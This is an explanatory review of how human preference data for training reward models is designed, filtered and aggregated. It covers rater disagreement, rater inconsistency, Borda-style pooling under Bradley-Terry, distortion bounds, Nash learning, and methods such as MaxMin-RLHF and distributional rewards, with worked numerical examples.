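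Wang and colleagues described HelpSteer's attributes as "not exhaustive" and found that the four besides helpfulness explained 73% of the variance in helpfulness. The remaining 27% includes rating errors and the effects of anything missing from the list. The list could be incomplete even if the figure were near 100%, because a quality that half the raters like and half dislike has little effect on the overall scores.

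Designers still influence the ratings when they drop the scales. HelpSteer3-Preference has no attribute scores, but its designers told raters of computer code to consider comments and coding style. A reward model trained only on those comparisons chose the correct program in 55% of pairs on one benchmark, barely above chance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style is part of the reason.

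Learning the dimensions from people's choices is a better response to the objection. The methods of Barreto and Shenfeld do this, as does *FaST* (2025), which discovers features from data and then learns only each user's weights for them. The designer no longer chooses the dimensions, but the raters and candidate answers still limit which ones can be found. Learned features can also be hard to interpret. Shenfeld and colleagues note that many different combinations of features and weights produce the same predictions, so a feature need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as warmth. That makes it harder for users to see or correct what a model has inferred about them.

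A developer who prefers named scales can test whether one is missing by looking at how raters choose between answers with equal scores. In HelpSteer2, raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Some of those preferences probably reflect differences in quality too small for a five-point scale. Pairs that tie on every attribute are more informative. If raters disagree about which answer in such a pair is better, and each rater keeps choosing the same kind of answer, the scales lack a dimension on which people differ. The raters' written reasons may then show what to call it.

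## Handling disagreement between raters

When three people judge the same pair of answers and one disagrees, a developer can store all three judgments, store only the majority's choice, or drop the pair. The last two practices are common, and both make the raters in the finished dataset seem to agree more than they did.

### How HelpSteer2's raters came to agree

Wang and colleagues raised agreement between raters on helpfulness in HelpSteer2, measured by kappa, from 0.465 to 0.706. They did this by clarifying the guidelines, keeping only the three closest ratings of each answer, and removing raters who seemed untrustworthy or consistently disagreed with others. They then dropped the pairs that raters still disagreed on most, raising kappa to 0.791. In total, they and their labelling company excluded about half of the ratings.

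They did this because their early trials suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. Conflicting ratings can make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a high score. The approach worked by their own measure, since they used only about 10,000 pairs to train the model that topped RewardBench in June 2024.

Normally three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three closest scores. Finally, the team dropped every pair in which the remaining scores for either answer still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the data.

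Only the clearer guidelines changed how raters understood the task. One clarification specified how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. A rule like that can prevent misunderstandings, but it can also impose a single interpretation on a prompt that different users might have meant differently.

The other three changes removed ratings, which can greatly increase measured agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that for every answer in a dataset, 60% of people would give it a 4 for helpfulness and 40% would give it a 1. The first three raters all match 28% of the time. Otherwise, their scores are three points apart, so two more people rate the answer. At least three of the five ratings must then match, and the team keeps three matching ones. Every answer ends up with three identical ratings, which are 4s in about 68% of cases and 1s in the rest. Kappa rises from 0 to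 1, and the final filter removes nothing.

HelpSteer2's raters were never that divided. But the rise in agreement from 0.465 to 0.706 reflects both better understanding and the removal of ratings, and the further rise to 0.791 comes from removal alone. On average, 3.41 people rated each answer, so keeping the closest three ratings and dropping the most divided pairs would exclude only about a fifth of all ratings. Half were excluded, most of them probably during the company's quality reviews, which included removing distrusted raters. Wang and colleagues knew they might be discarding real opinions. They allowed differences of up to two points because some disagreement reflects individual preference rather than misunderstanding.

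Filters of this kind may also affect the answers raters give. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the client wants, because honest dissent could cost them money. A rater who knows that frequent disagreement leads to removal has a reason to guess the majority view, and later analysis cannot recover an opinion the rater never gave.

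### What the discarded ratings contained

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released every rater's judgments for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, with help from the datasets' creators. Both datasets had previously offered only combined labels. The team includes HelpSteer2's lead author and is different from the one behind Community Alignment. They also restored the HelpSteer2 pairs that the final filter had removed, bringing that dataset to about 12,000 pairs. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four of 189 people recruited through Prolific.

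One study counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had a strong preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read samples of the pairs on which raters disagreed and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

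| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
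| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements are about style or unclear requests. When a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, raters disagreed over whether they preferred the 356-word answer or the 53-word one. A HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input, both of which are defensible readings of the request.

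Moral values hardly appear in the table except through refusals, for example when a user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. This is partly because of the prompts. MultiPref includes some from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests, but HelpSteer2's come mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. In DICES, where users tried to provoke bad answers, all the disagreement was about safety. People may therefore disagree about values more often than the table suggests, but a developer who wants to serve people with different preferences in everyday use should probably start with length and format.

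The percentages are rough. When three of the researchers checked the categories on 50 further pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6. More importantly, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and did not ask the raters. A disagreement that appears to be about length may have arisen because one rater missed a mistake halfway through the longer answer.

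### How models score divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two answers very different scores when people agree on the better one, and similar scores when people are split. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the average gap between the two answers' scores on pairs left out of training. The gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear win than for a tie.

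Majority labels might explain why the models fail to identify divided pairs, so the researchers also trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual vote. This made the models less confident on all types of pairs, but no better at identifying the divided ones. On MultiPref, the average probability of the favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% for pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% for agreed ties. When a strongly divided pair was compared with an agreed one, the divided pair had the smaller gap between its two answers' scores only 44 to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance, whether the models were trained on majority labels or on all votes.

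Zhang and colleagues address this by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Suppose two answers have the same average score. If the difference between their scores varies little from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of people will see a tie (a difference of less than 0.5). With a standard deviation of 2, only 20% will see a tie, while about 23% will strongly prefer the first answer and another 23% the second (a difference of more than 1.5). A single-number model treats these two situations alike. The new models predicted which answer people preferred about as well as single-number models did, and they correctly identified which pair of answers divided raters 58 to 65% of the time. That is an improvement, but it is still too unreliable to replace asking several people.

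LLM judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When raters disagreed over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge favoured the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it scored answers covering several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and requests for clarification 6.94. A model would therefore lose points for asking first, even if its developer had good reasons for making it do so.

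### Raters who disagree with themselves

A rater who disagrees with the others might not hold a lasting opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion while answering.

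The paper compares scores that the same PRISM participant gave to near-identical exchanges. Of the 683 pairs of ratings, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. This rate is doubtful because the paper also reports an average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. For both figures to be right, those 136 pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues then studied the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as the result of confusion or inattention, and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers selected these pairs for their large gaps, so the pairs don't show how common inconsistency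 is. Some of the gaps may be better explained by the way PRISM participants usually rated an answer alongside others. A greeting could have scored 100 next to a poor reply and 50 next to a better one.

In PluriHarms, the second dataset the researchers examined, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

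Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments bias the data towards leniency. But the scale itself may create part of this link, because a person who rates almost everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters also removes lenient ones, and the filter suppresses an opinion much as HelpSteer2's could. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

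*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a cleaner but very small test. Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. When their choices changed, they may sometimes have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

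These numbers matter for the interpretation of *Diverging Preferences*. Suppose everyone has a lasting preference and states it correctly with probability q. They then make the same choice twice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

A repeat rate of 68% implies that a judgment matches the rater's lasting preference with probability q = 0.8. If four people with identical lasting preferences judge a pair, there is then a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴) that they disagree. Even with q = 0.9, the chance is 34%, not far below the 39% of pairs that diverged in MultiPref. The number of diverging pairs is therefore weak evidence that people have different tastes. Strong preferences on both sides are better evidence because strong preferences were more stable in the repeat test, though about a quarter of them still changed within three days.

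The study that ran the repeat test therefore used only strong preferences to train and test its reward model. This reduces noise, but it also removes people with mild but real preferences, such as someone who always slightly prefers short answers.

### When several answers are acceptable

Two raters who find both answers good may pick different ones when forced to choose, which makes them appear to disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore let raters accept as many answers as they liked. Its 107 prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work, based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Each prompt had three answers, and three of the study's 20 Malaysian participants marked every answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason.

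The paper illustrates the idea with the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A dataset with one winning answer per question would have to treat one of these years as the worse answer.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three raters accepted more than one answer. Chua and colleagues call the additional accepted answers a hidden consensus. A method that keeps only the winning answer would discard them. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one about language and national identity.

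However, the 79% is weak evidence of consensus, because the raters accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two of three raters would have accepted a given answer 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had more than one such answer, which is no lower than the observed figure. When all three raters had to accept an answer, 21.5% of prompts had more than one such answer, compared with about 18% expected by chance. With 107 prompts, that difference could easily be luck.

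The study is more convincing about individuals. In 70% of cases, a person accepted more than one answer, which a forced choice would have hidden. The study also shows that picking a single winner can be arbitrary, since two or more answers tied for first place in 41% of prompts. Answers in position A won 57 prompts and those in position B won 36, although B received more acceptances overall (220 against 212). Tie-breaking may have produced A's lead.

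### What the choice does to a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect the finished model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five scales, including toxicity. An old model without safety training had written the answers. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

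The researchers made five versions of the training data from the toxicity ratings. They used DPO to train seven language models on each version, then had GPT-4o-mini score how toxic the trained models' answers were. The table gives the average change in toxicity compared with the same models before DPO.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
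| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, but the versions of the dataset also differ in size. The full version has 5,475 ratings, while only about 260 answers can have had unanimous ratings, so the poor result for unanimous ratings in the last row may just be due to a shortage of data.

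The comparison between averages and majorities is fairer, since both have roughly one label per answer. If three people score an answer's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2. Averaging gives a single alarmed rater some influence, which may be why the models became less toxic. Majority voting did hardly better than using one person's score, so it lost most of the benefit of having several raters.

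The method of handling disagreement affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035, while the difference between keeping every rating and majority voting was 0.084. But lower toxicity is a safety goal and doesn't show that a model represents more people. Giving more weight to the most sensitive rater would reduce toxicity even if most users found the answers too cautious.

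*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three people. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and when one chose "hateful" and another "offensive", their highlights often overlapped heavily. Many raters evidently relied on the same words but disagreed about whether they were hateful or offensive, although highlights overlapped just as much between raters who chose the same label.

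Muhumuza and colleagues trained three small language models: one on majority labels, one on soft labels (the share of raters who chose each label) and one that predicted each rater's label separately and averaged the predictions. All three were right about 80% of the time on posts where raters agreed, but only 55 to 58% of the time where they didn't. The researchers conclude that better training can't repair a poorly designed labelling task. But accuracy counts only one label per post as right, so a model that correctly predicts a dissenting rater's label is marked wrong. Confidence is a more useful measure here. When the models misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, the one trained on majority labels was 71% confident on average, compared with 65% for the one trained on soft labels and 50% for the one that predicted raters separately.

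Soft labels are now practical for preference data too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on them using MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, which is possible only because individual judgments are available. But developers still define valid disagreement in different ways. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines it as raters ranking two answers in the same order but differing on how good they are. For example, one rater might call the answers "good" and "normal" while another calls them "good" and "bad". This definition excludes disagreement about which answer is better.

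### Telling error, ambiguity and taste apart

A developer who keeps all judgments still has to work out what each disagreement means. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) start from a model that separates the effects of the item, the rater and chance, much like the one Saakyan and colleagues used for safety ratings. For subjective tasks, they also allow an item's true value to differ from person to person. Developers can distinguish such a personal value from momentary noise only by asking the same person again.

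Asking raters for their reasons helps to identify mistakes. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and give a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if its author no longer accepted any of the reasons given for it.

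When raters reviewed their own labels, they found at least one error in 37.6% of the items. Removing these errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a measure similar to kappa, and items still had 1.5 different labels on average. Agreement rose to 0.69 when a label was kept only if it convinced most of the other raters, but that test can eliminate a minority view, whereas raters who review their own labels withdraw only what they consider wrong. The review took about 15 hours per person, on top of 26 hours for the original labels. The raters were judging logical relations between sentences, which have firmer rules than taste, so the method would probably find fewer clear errors in preference data.

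For a preference dataset, a developer could combine these ideas on a sample of the pairs:

1. Store every judgment with an anonymous rater ID, and flag suspicious judgments instead of deleting them.
2. Have at least ten people judge each pair in the sample. With three raters, a two-to-one split occurs 72% of the time if the population is divided 60 to 40, but also 27% of the time if it is divided 90 to 10. With ten raters, at least three choose the less popular answer 83% of the time in the first population and only 7% of the time in the second.
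3. Ask for a short reason, and let people say that both answers are acceptable or that the prompt is unclear.
4. After a few days or weeks, ask the same people about some of the pairs again, with the two answers in the opposite order. About 330 repeated comparisons would give the repeat rate to within roughly five percentage points, or more if a few people supply most of them.
5. Only then show people the reasons that they and others gave, and let them withdraw their own choices. Doing this earlier would influence the repeated judgments.

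The repeat rate shows how much of a disagreement is lasting:

settled share = (repeat agreement − agreement between people) / (1 − agreement between people)

The settled share has the same form as kappa, with agreement between different people in place of chance agreement. It is 0 if everyone is undecided and 1 if everyone has a fixed taste. In the 60 to 40 split over the panicking speaker, two different people agree 52% of the time. If people repeat their own choice 76% of the time, the settled share is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5, so half of the variation comes from lasting differences between people. Raters who remember their earlier choice will raise this figure.

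| Source of disagreement | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The reason contains a false claim about an answer, or the rater withdraws the choice | Correct the judgment or leave it out of training |
| Ambiguity | Reasons assume different situations, and people agree once the prompt has more context | Clarify the prompt, or include an answer that asks what the user means |
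| Unstable opinion | The same person switches when asked again | Treat it as a weak preference or a tie |
| Settled difference | The same person repeats the choice and gives a reason that fits the answers | Keep both sides |

Raters can disagree consistently without differing in taste. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own choice every time, which would make the disagreement look like a difference in taste. Their reasons would show that they had interpreted the word differently, and a clearer instruction might bring them to agree.

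## Turning many people's choices into a training signal

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so training merges the choices of people who want different things into one ranking, even when the dataset records both sides of their disagreement. Developers rarely choose the merging rule, which follows from the Bradley-Terry formula and matches the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

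### Pooled training counts wins

An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against all the other answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled choices ranks answers by this score. The reasoning is short if raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the model can give each answer any score:

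1. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. At the best fit, moving one answer's score up or down no longer helps. With the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens when the number of wins the scores predict for each answer equals the number it actually had.
2. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it also has more predicted wins in total.
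3. Since predicted and actual wins are equal, the answer with the higher score also has more actual wins. Ranking by score and ranking by share of wins therefore give the same order.

Suppose 100 people judge three answers to the panicking speaker: the warm one, the blunt one and a curt "You'll be fine." Sixty like warm best, then blunt, then curt. The other 40 like blunt best, then curt, then warm. Everyone always chooses the answer they like better.

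| Share of people choosing | Over warm | Over blunt | Over curt | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blunt | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Curt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt answer gets the highest score, so the model learns to write it, although 60 out of 100 people prefer the warm one. The fitted formula scores blunt about 0.3 points above warm, which implies that blunt would win 58% of their direct comparisons, when it actually wins 40%. Warm would have come first if the developer had never included the curt answer, which nobody likes best.

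That outcome is defensible, since blunt is everybody's first or second choice and warm is the last choice of 40 people. But it depends on which answers happened to be compared. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for Borda voting in general. If the 60 people who like warm best pretended to like blunt least, warm would win with 60%, ahead of curt with 50% and blunt with 40%.

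*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists ways that real preference data differs from an election. Voters usually rank a fixed set of candidates, whereas each rater sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible answers, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged. The Borda result therefore describes the direction in which pooled training pulls the scores, not the exact ranking a neural network will learn.

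The result also depends on the model favouring the highest-scoring answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that instead chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the model faces the same mix of prompts in training and in use. On average across prompts, each person then fares exactly as well as if the model had picked a rater at random for every prompt and copied that rater's choice. If raters choose consistently, they gain nothing by lying. As a developer optimises harder, the voting rule therefore shifts from something like a lottery among raters to nearly always choosing the answer that wins the count.

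### When the winner isn't the best on average

Counting how often each response wins ignores how strongly people prefer it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from wealthy families. These customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the wealthy majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

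Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training still ranks answers by their average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and equally spread for every answer. This condition fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about, say, application deadlines. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be an advantage, since a rule that gives more weight to stronger preferences could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

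An example with two answers shows what is at stake. Utilities run from 0 to 1.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

B is clearly better on average. Whether B wins most comparisons depends on how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a gap of β × (utility of A − utility of B). Here β measures that reliability and is unrelated to the penalty setting in DPO. With β = 5, the 60 people choose A only 62% of the time, because they hardly care which answer they get, while the other 40 choose B 98% of the time. B therefore wins about 62% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.98).

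With β = 50, almost everyone always chooses the answer they value more, and A wins about 60% of comparisons. A model that always gives the winning answer provides an average utility of 0.40 instead of a possible 0.66, a loss factor of 0.66 / 0.40 = 1.65. The winner changes at a β of about 16. More consistent raters produce a worse result here because inconsistent choices are the only evidence in the comparisons that some raters' preferences are weak.

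### How large the loss can get

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this loss factor distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers

A method's overall distortion is its worst result across all possible populations. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses with the same β, and that data is unlimited. They compare RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in their analysis, with Nash learning from human feedback.

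Nash learning treats training as a game between two models, without scoring their answers. Both models answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the winner. The method looks for a model that wins at least half the time against any other. If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by the same margin, the solution is a model that gives each answer a third of the time.

For large β, the limits on distortion are roughly as follows:

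| Method | Training can move the model anywhere | Model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

The proof for Nash learning shows where β/2 comes from. Let ℓ = [1/(1 + exp(−β)) − 1/2] / β. For any person and any two answers x and y, the chance of choosing x satisfies

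P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ β × [utility of x / 4 − ℓ × utility of y]

Now let x come from the Nash model and y from the model with the highest average utility. The Nash model wins at least half the time against any other model, so the left side is at least 0 on average. The best model's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash model's. For β = 5 this factor is 2.5, and for large β it approaches β/2.

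RLHF does worse when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice. Suppose raters mostly compare answers A and B with a popular answer C, and rarely with each other. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C. If the starting model almost never writes C, training has to choose between A and B based on those scores. A tiny group that loves B can push B's score above A's, even if A is far better on average. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can fail this badly when the compared answers come from the starting model, as they often do.

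These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In the 60 to 40 example with β = 50, the actual loss factor is 1.65, while the limit for Nash learning is 25. Nash learning doesn't reduce the loss there, because with only two answers it also picks the majority's choice. Among the warm, blunt and curt answers, it always picks warm, which beats both others. The curt answer doesn't affect its choice, but 40 people get their least favourite answer every time. Gölz and colleagues make a good case that Nash learning is safer for average utility, but not that it represents minorities better.

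### What the votes can't reveal

The limit in the last row of the table applies to every method because the necessary information isn't in the data. If people almost always choose the option they value more, two different populations can produce the same votes. In the first, 60 people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and 40 value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. In the second, 60 value A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, and 40 value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. A wins about 60% of comparisons in both, but B has the higher average value in the first (0.66 to 0.40) and A in the second (0.74 to 0.30). A developer can't determine which population produced the votes by applying any formula to them.

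Noisier choices help, but not always. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which the votes remain uninformative for any β. For β = 5, it looks roughly like this. One answer is special. A fifth of people value it at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values it at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer then wins

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so every comparison in the dataset looks like a coin toss. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, and the rest have 0.08. If each person makes only one comparison, a method can do no better than guess which answer is special.

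A second comparison from each person can break the tie. The people who love the special answer choose it nearly every time, so people pick it in both of their comparisons about 31% of the time, rather than the 25% expected from coin tosses. This assumes that a person's two choices differ only through independent noise. It also requires a dataset that records who made each choice and a method that uses that record. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit holds for RLHF and Nash learning however many comparisons each person provides, because neither uses patterns within a person's choices.

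Comparisons can fail to identify the best option even if people never disagree. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that cannot tell which of its strategies suits which prompt. For example, such a model might have two strategies for answering ten mathematics problems. On eight easy problems, a direct answer is worth 1 and a careful one with extra checking is worth 0.9. On two hard problems, the direct answer is wrong and worth 0, while the careful one is worth 0.9. The direct strategy wins 80% of comparisons but averages 0.8, against 0.9 for the careful strategy. Zhao and colleagues proved that even with unlimited, perfectly consistent comparisons, the loss factor can grow with the square root of the number of strategies. Their model of training is highly simplified, but the example shows why they want people to give numerical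 scores as well.

### What the MaxMin-RLHF theorem rules out

Average utility can be high while one group does badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, examine this with what they call an impossibility result. They compare a reward model fitted to everybody with one fitted only to group u, and prove that the two must differ by at least

ε × (1 − share of group u) / (4D)

The number ε measures how much more group u's choices differ from another group's than any third group's choices differ from that same group's. D is an upper limit on the size of the features the model uses to compute its scores. The theorem shows that a language model trained on the shared reward must serve group u less well than a model trained for that group alone. The shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

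The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the data is unlimited, and that one group is more different than any other. Chakraborty and colleagues call this group the minority, but they define it by how different its choices are, so it could contain most of the population.

The theorem rules out a single reward model that is ideal for every group. It doesn't show that another way of training one shared model would avoid the shortfall. If one group wants warmth and another wants bluntness, any single answer will disappoint at least one group, including an answer from the method Chakraborty and colleagues propose. The theorem also doesn't show that the shortfall is large in practice.

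Experiments with simulated raters provide some evidence that a reward model predicts a group's choices less accurately when that group is heavily outnumbered. GPT-4 played two groups of raters with different preferences, and a single reward model learned from both groups' choices. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the other, below the 50% expected from guessing. The preferences of real groups overlap far more than those of these simulated groups, so the drop would probably be smaller with human raters.

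### Remedies for a single average

Developers can change what the reward model predicts, whom training protects, how answers compete or how many reward models there are.

**Distributional rewards.** Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each answer's score with a range of scores. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability of choosing A over B is

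Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method needs no rater IDs. It can infer a wide range from pooled data because a divisive answer wins about half its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, while an answer that people agree on usually beats the bad ones and loses to the good ones.

To test it, the researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained models on each part and on both together, without revealing which instruction the raters had followed. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness, 77% for harmlessness and only 53% for the combined data, so the model had detected the hidden conflict. They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, to penalise answers that one of the two standards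 would reject. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The cautious versions did so 13% and 20% of the time, and were about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness.

Avoiding divisive answers makes more sense for safety than for taste. A model that avoids all of them would drop both warmth and bluntness and become bland. The predicted range also doesn't show which people like an answer. Similar models in *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, were only modestly better than chance at identifying the pairs that divided raters.

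In MixDPO, Imai and colleagues use a distribution differently, replacing DPO's fixed β with a learned range of values so that some comparisons count as stronger preferences than others. They found that in PRISM and Community Alignment, a model trained with ordinary DPO tended to fit the smallest education groups less well than the overall average suggested. On PRISM, MixDPO improved the average fit across subgroups, with each counted equally, without using subgroup labels for training. Because β is always positive, MixDPO can represent differences in how strongly people prefer warmth, but not people who prefer the opposite.

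*MaxMin-RLHF* aims to protect the worst-off group of raters. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its raters, and repeats until the groups settle. Then, at every step of training, it improves the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest reward. In the test with two groups simulated by GPT-4, four rounds of assigning and refitting were enough to sort all the raters correctly.

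Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge how often a trained model's answers beat the original model's. Across three pairs of groups, the model trained with their method won 56 to 60% of comparisons when judged by the smaller group's preferences. With ordinary training, the win rate was 45 to 46% on data with a ten to one imbalance and 52 to 54% with equal numbers of raters. Balancing the data therefore accounts for at least half of the improvement in two of the three cases. The test had only 50 prompts, so the remaining gain of two to eight points could easily be chance.

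In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The method produced reviews that were both, but these preferences don't conflict directly, as preferences for warmth and bluntness do. Comparing groups is also difficult because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores fits its choices equally well but makes that group look better off. Someone has to decide how to put the groups on a common scale before the method can identify the worst-off one.

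**Nash learning** needs only pooled comparisons, but they have to cover enough pairs of answers to show which answer beats which. Its advantage is a guarantee that holds regardless of which pairs raters compared. Gölz and colleagues provide only theory and did not train any models.

**Personal reward models** learn weights for each new user from about 10 to 30 comparisons. They remove the need to average people's preferences when each person can have their own answer. If everyone has to share one model, the personal weights still show who gains and who loses from it.

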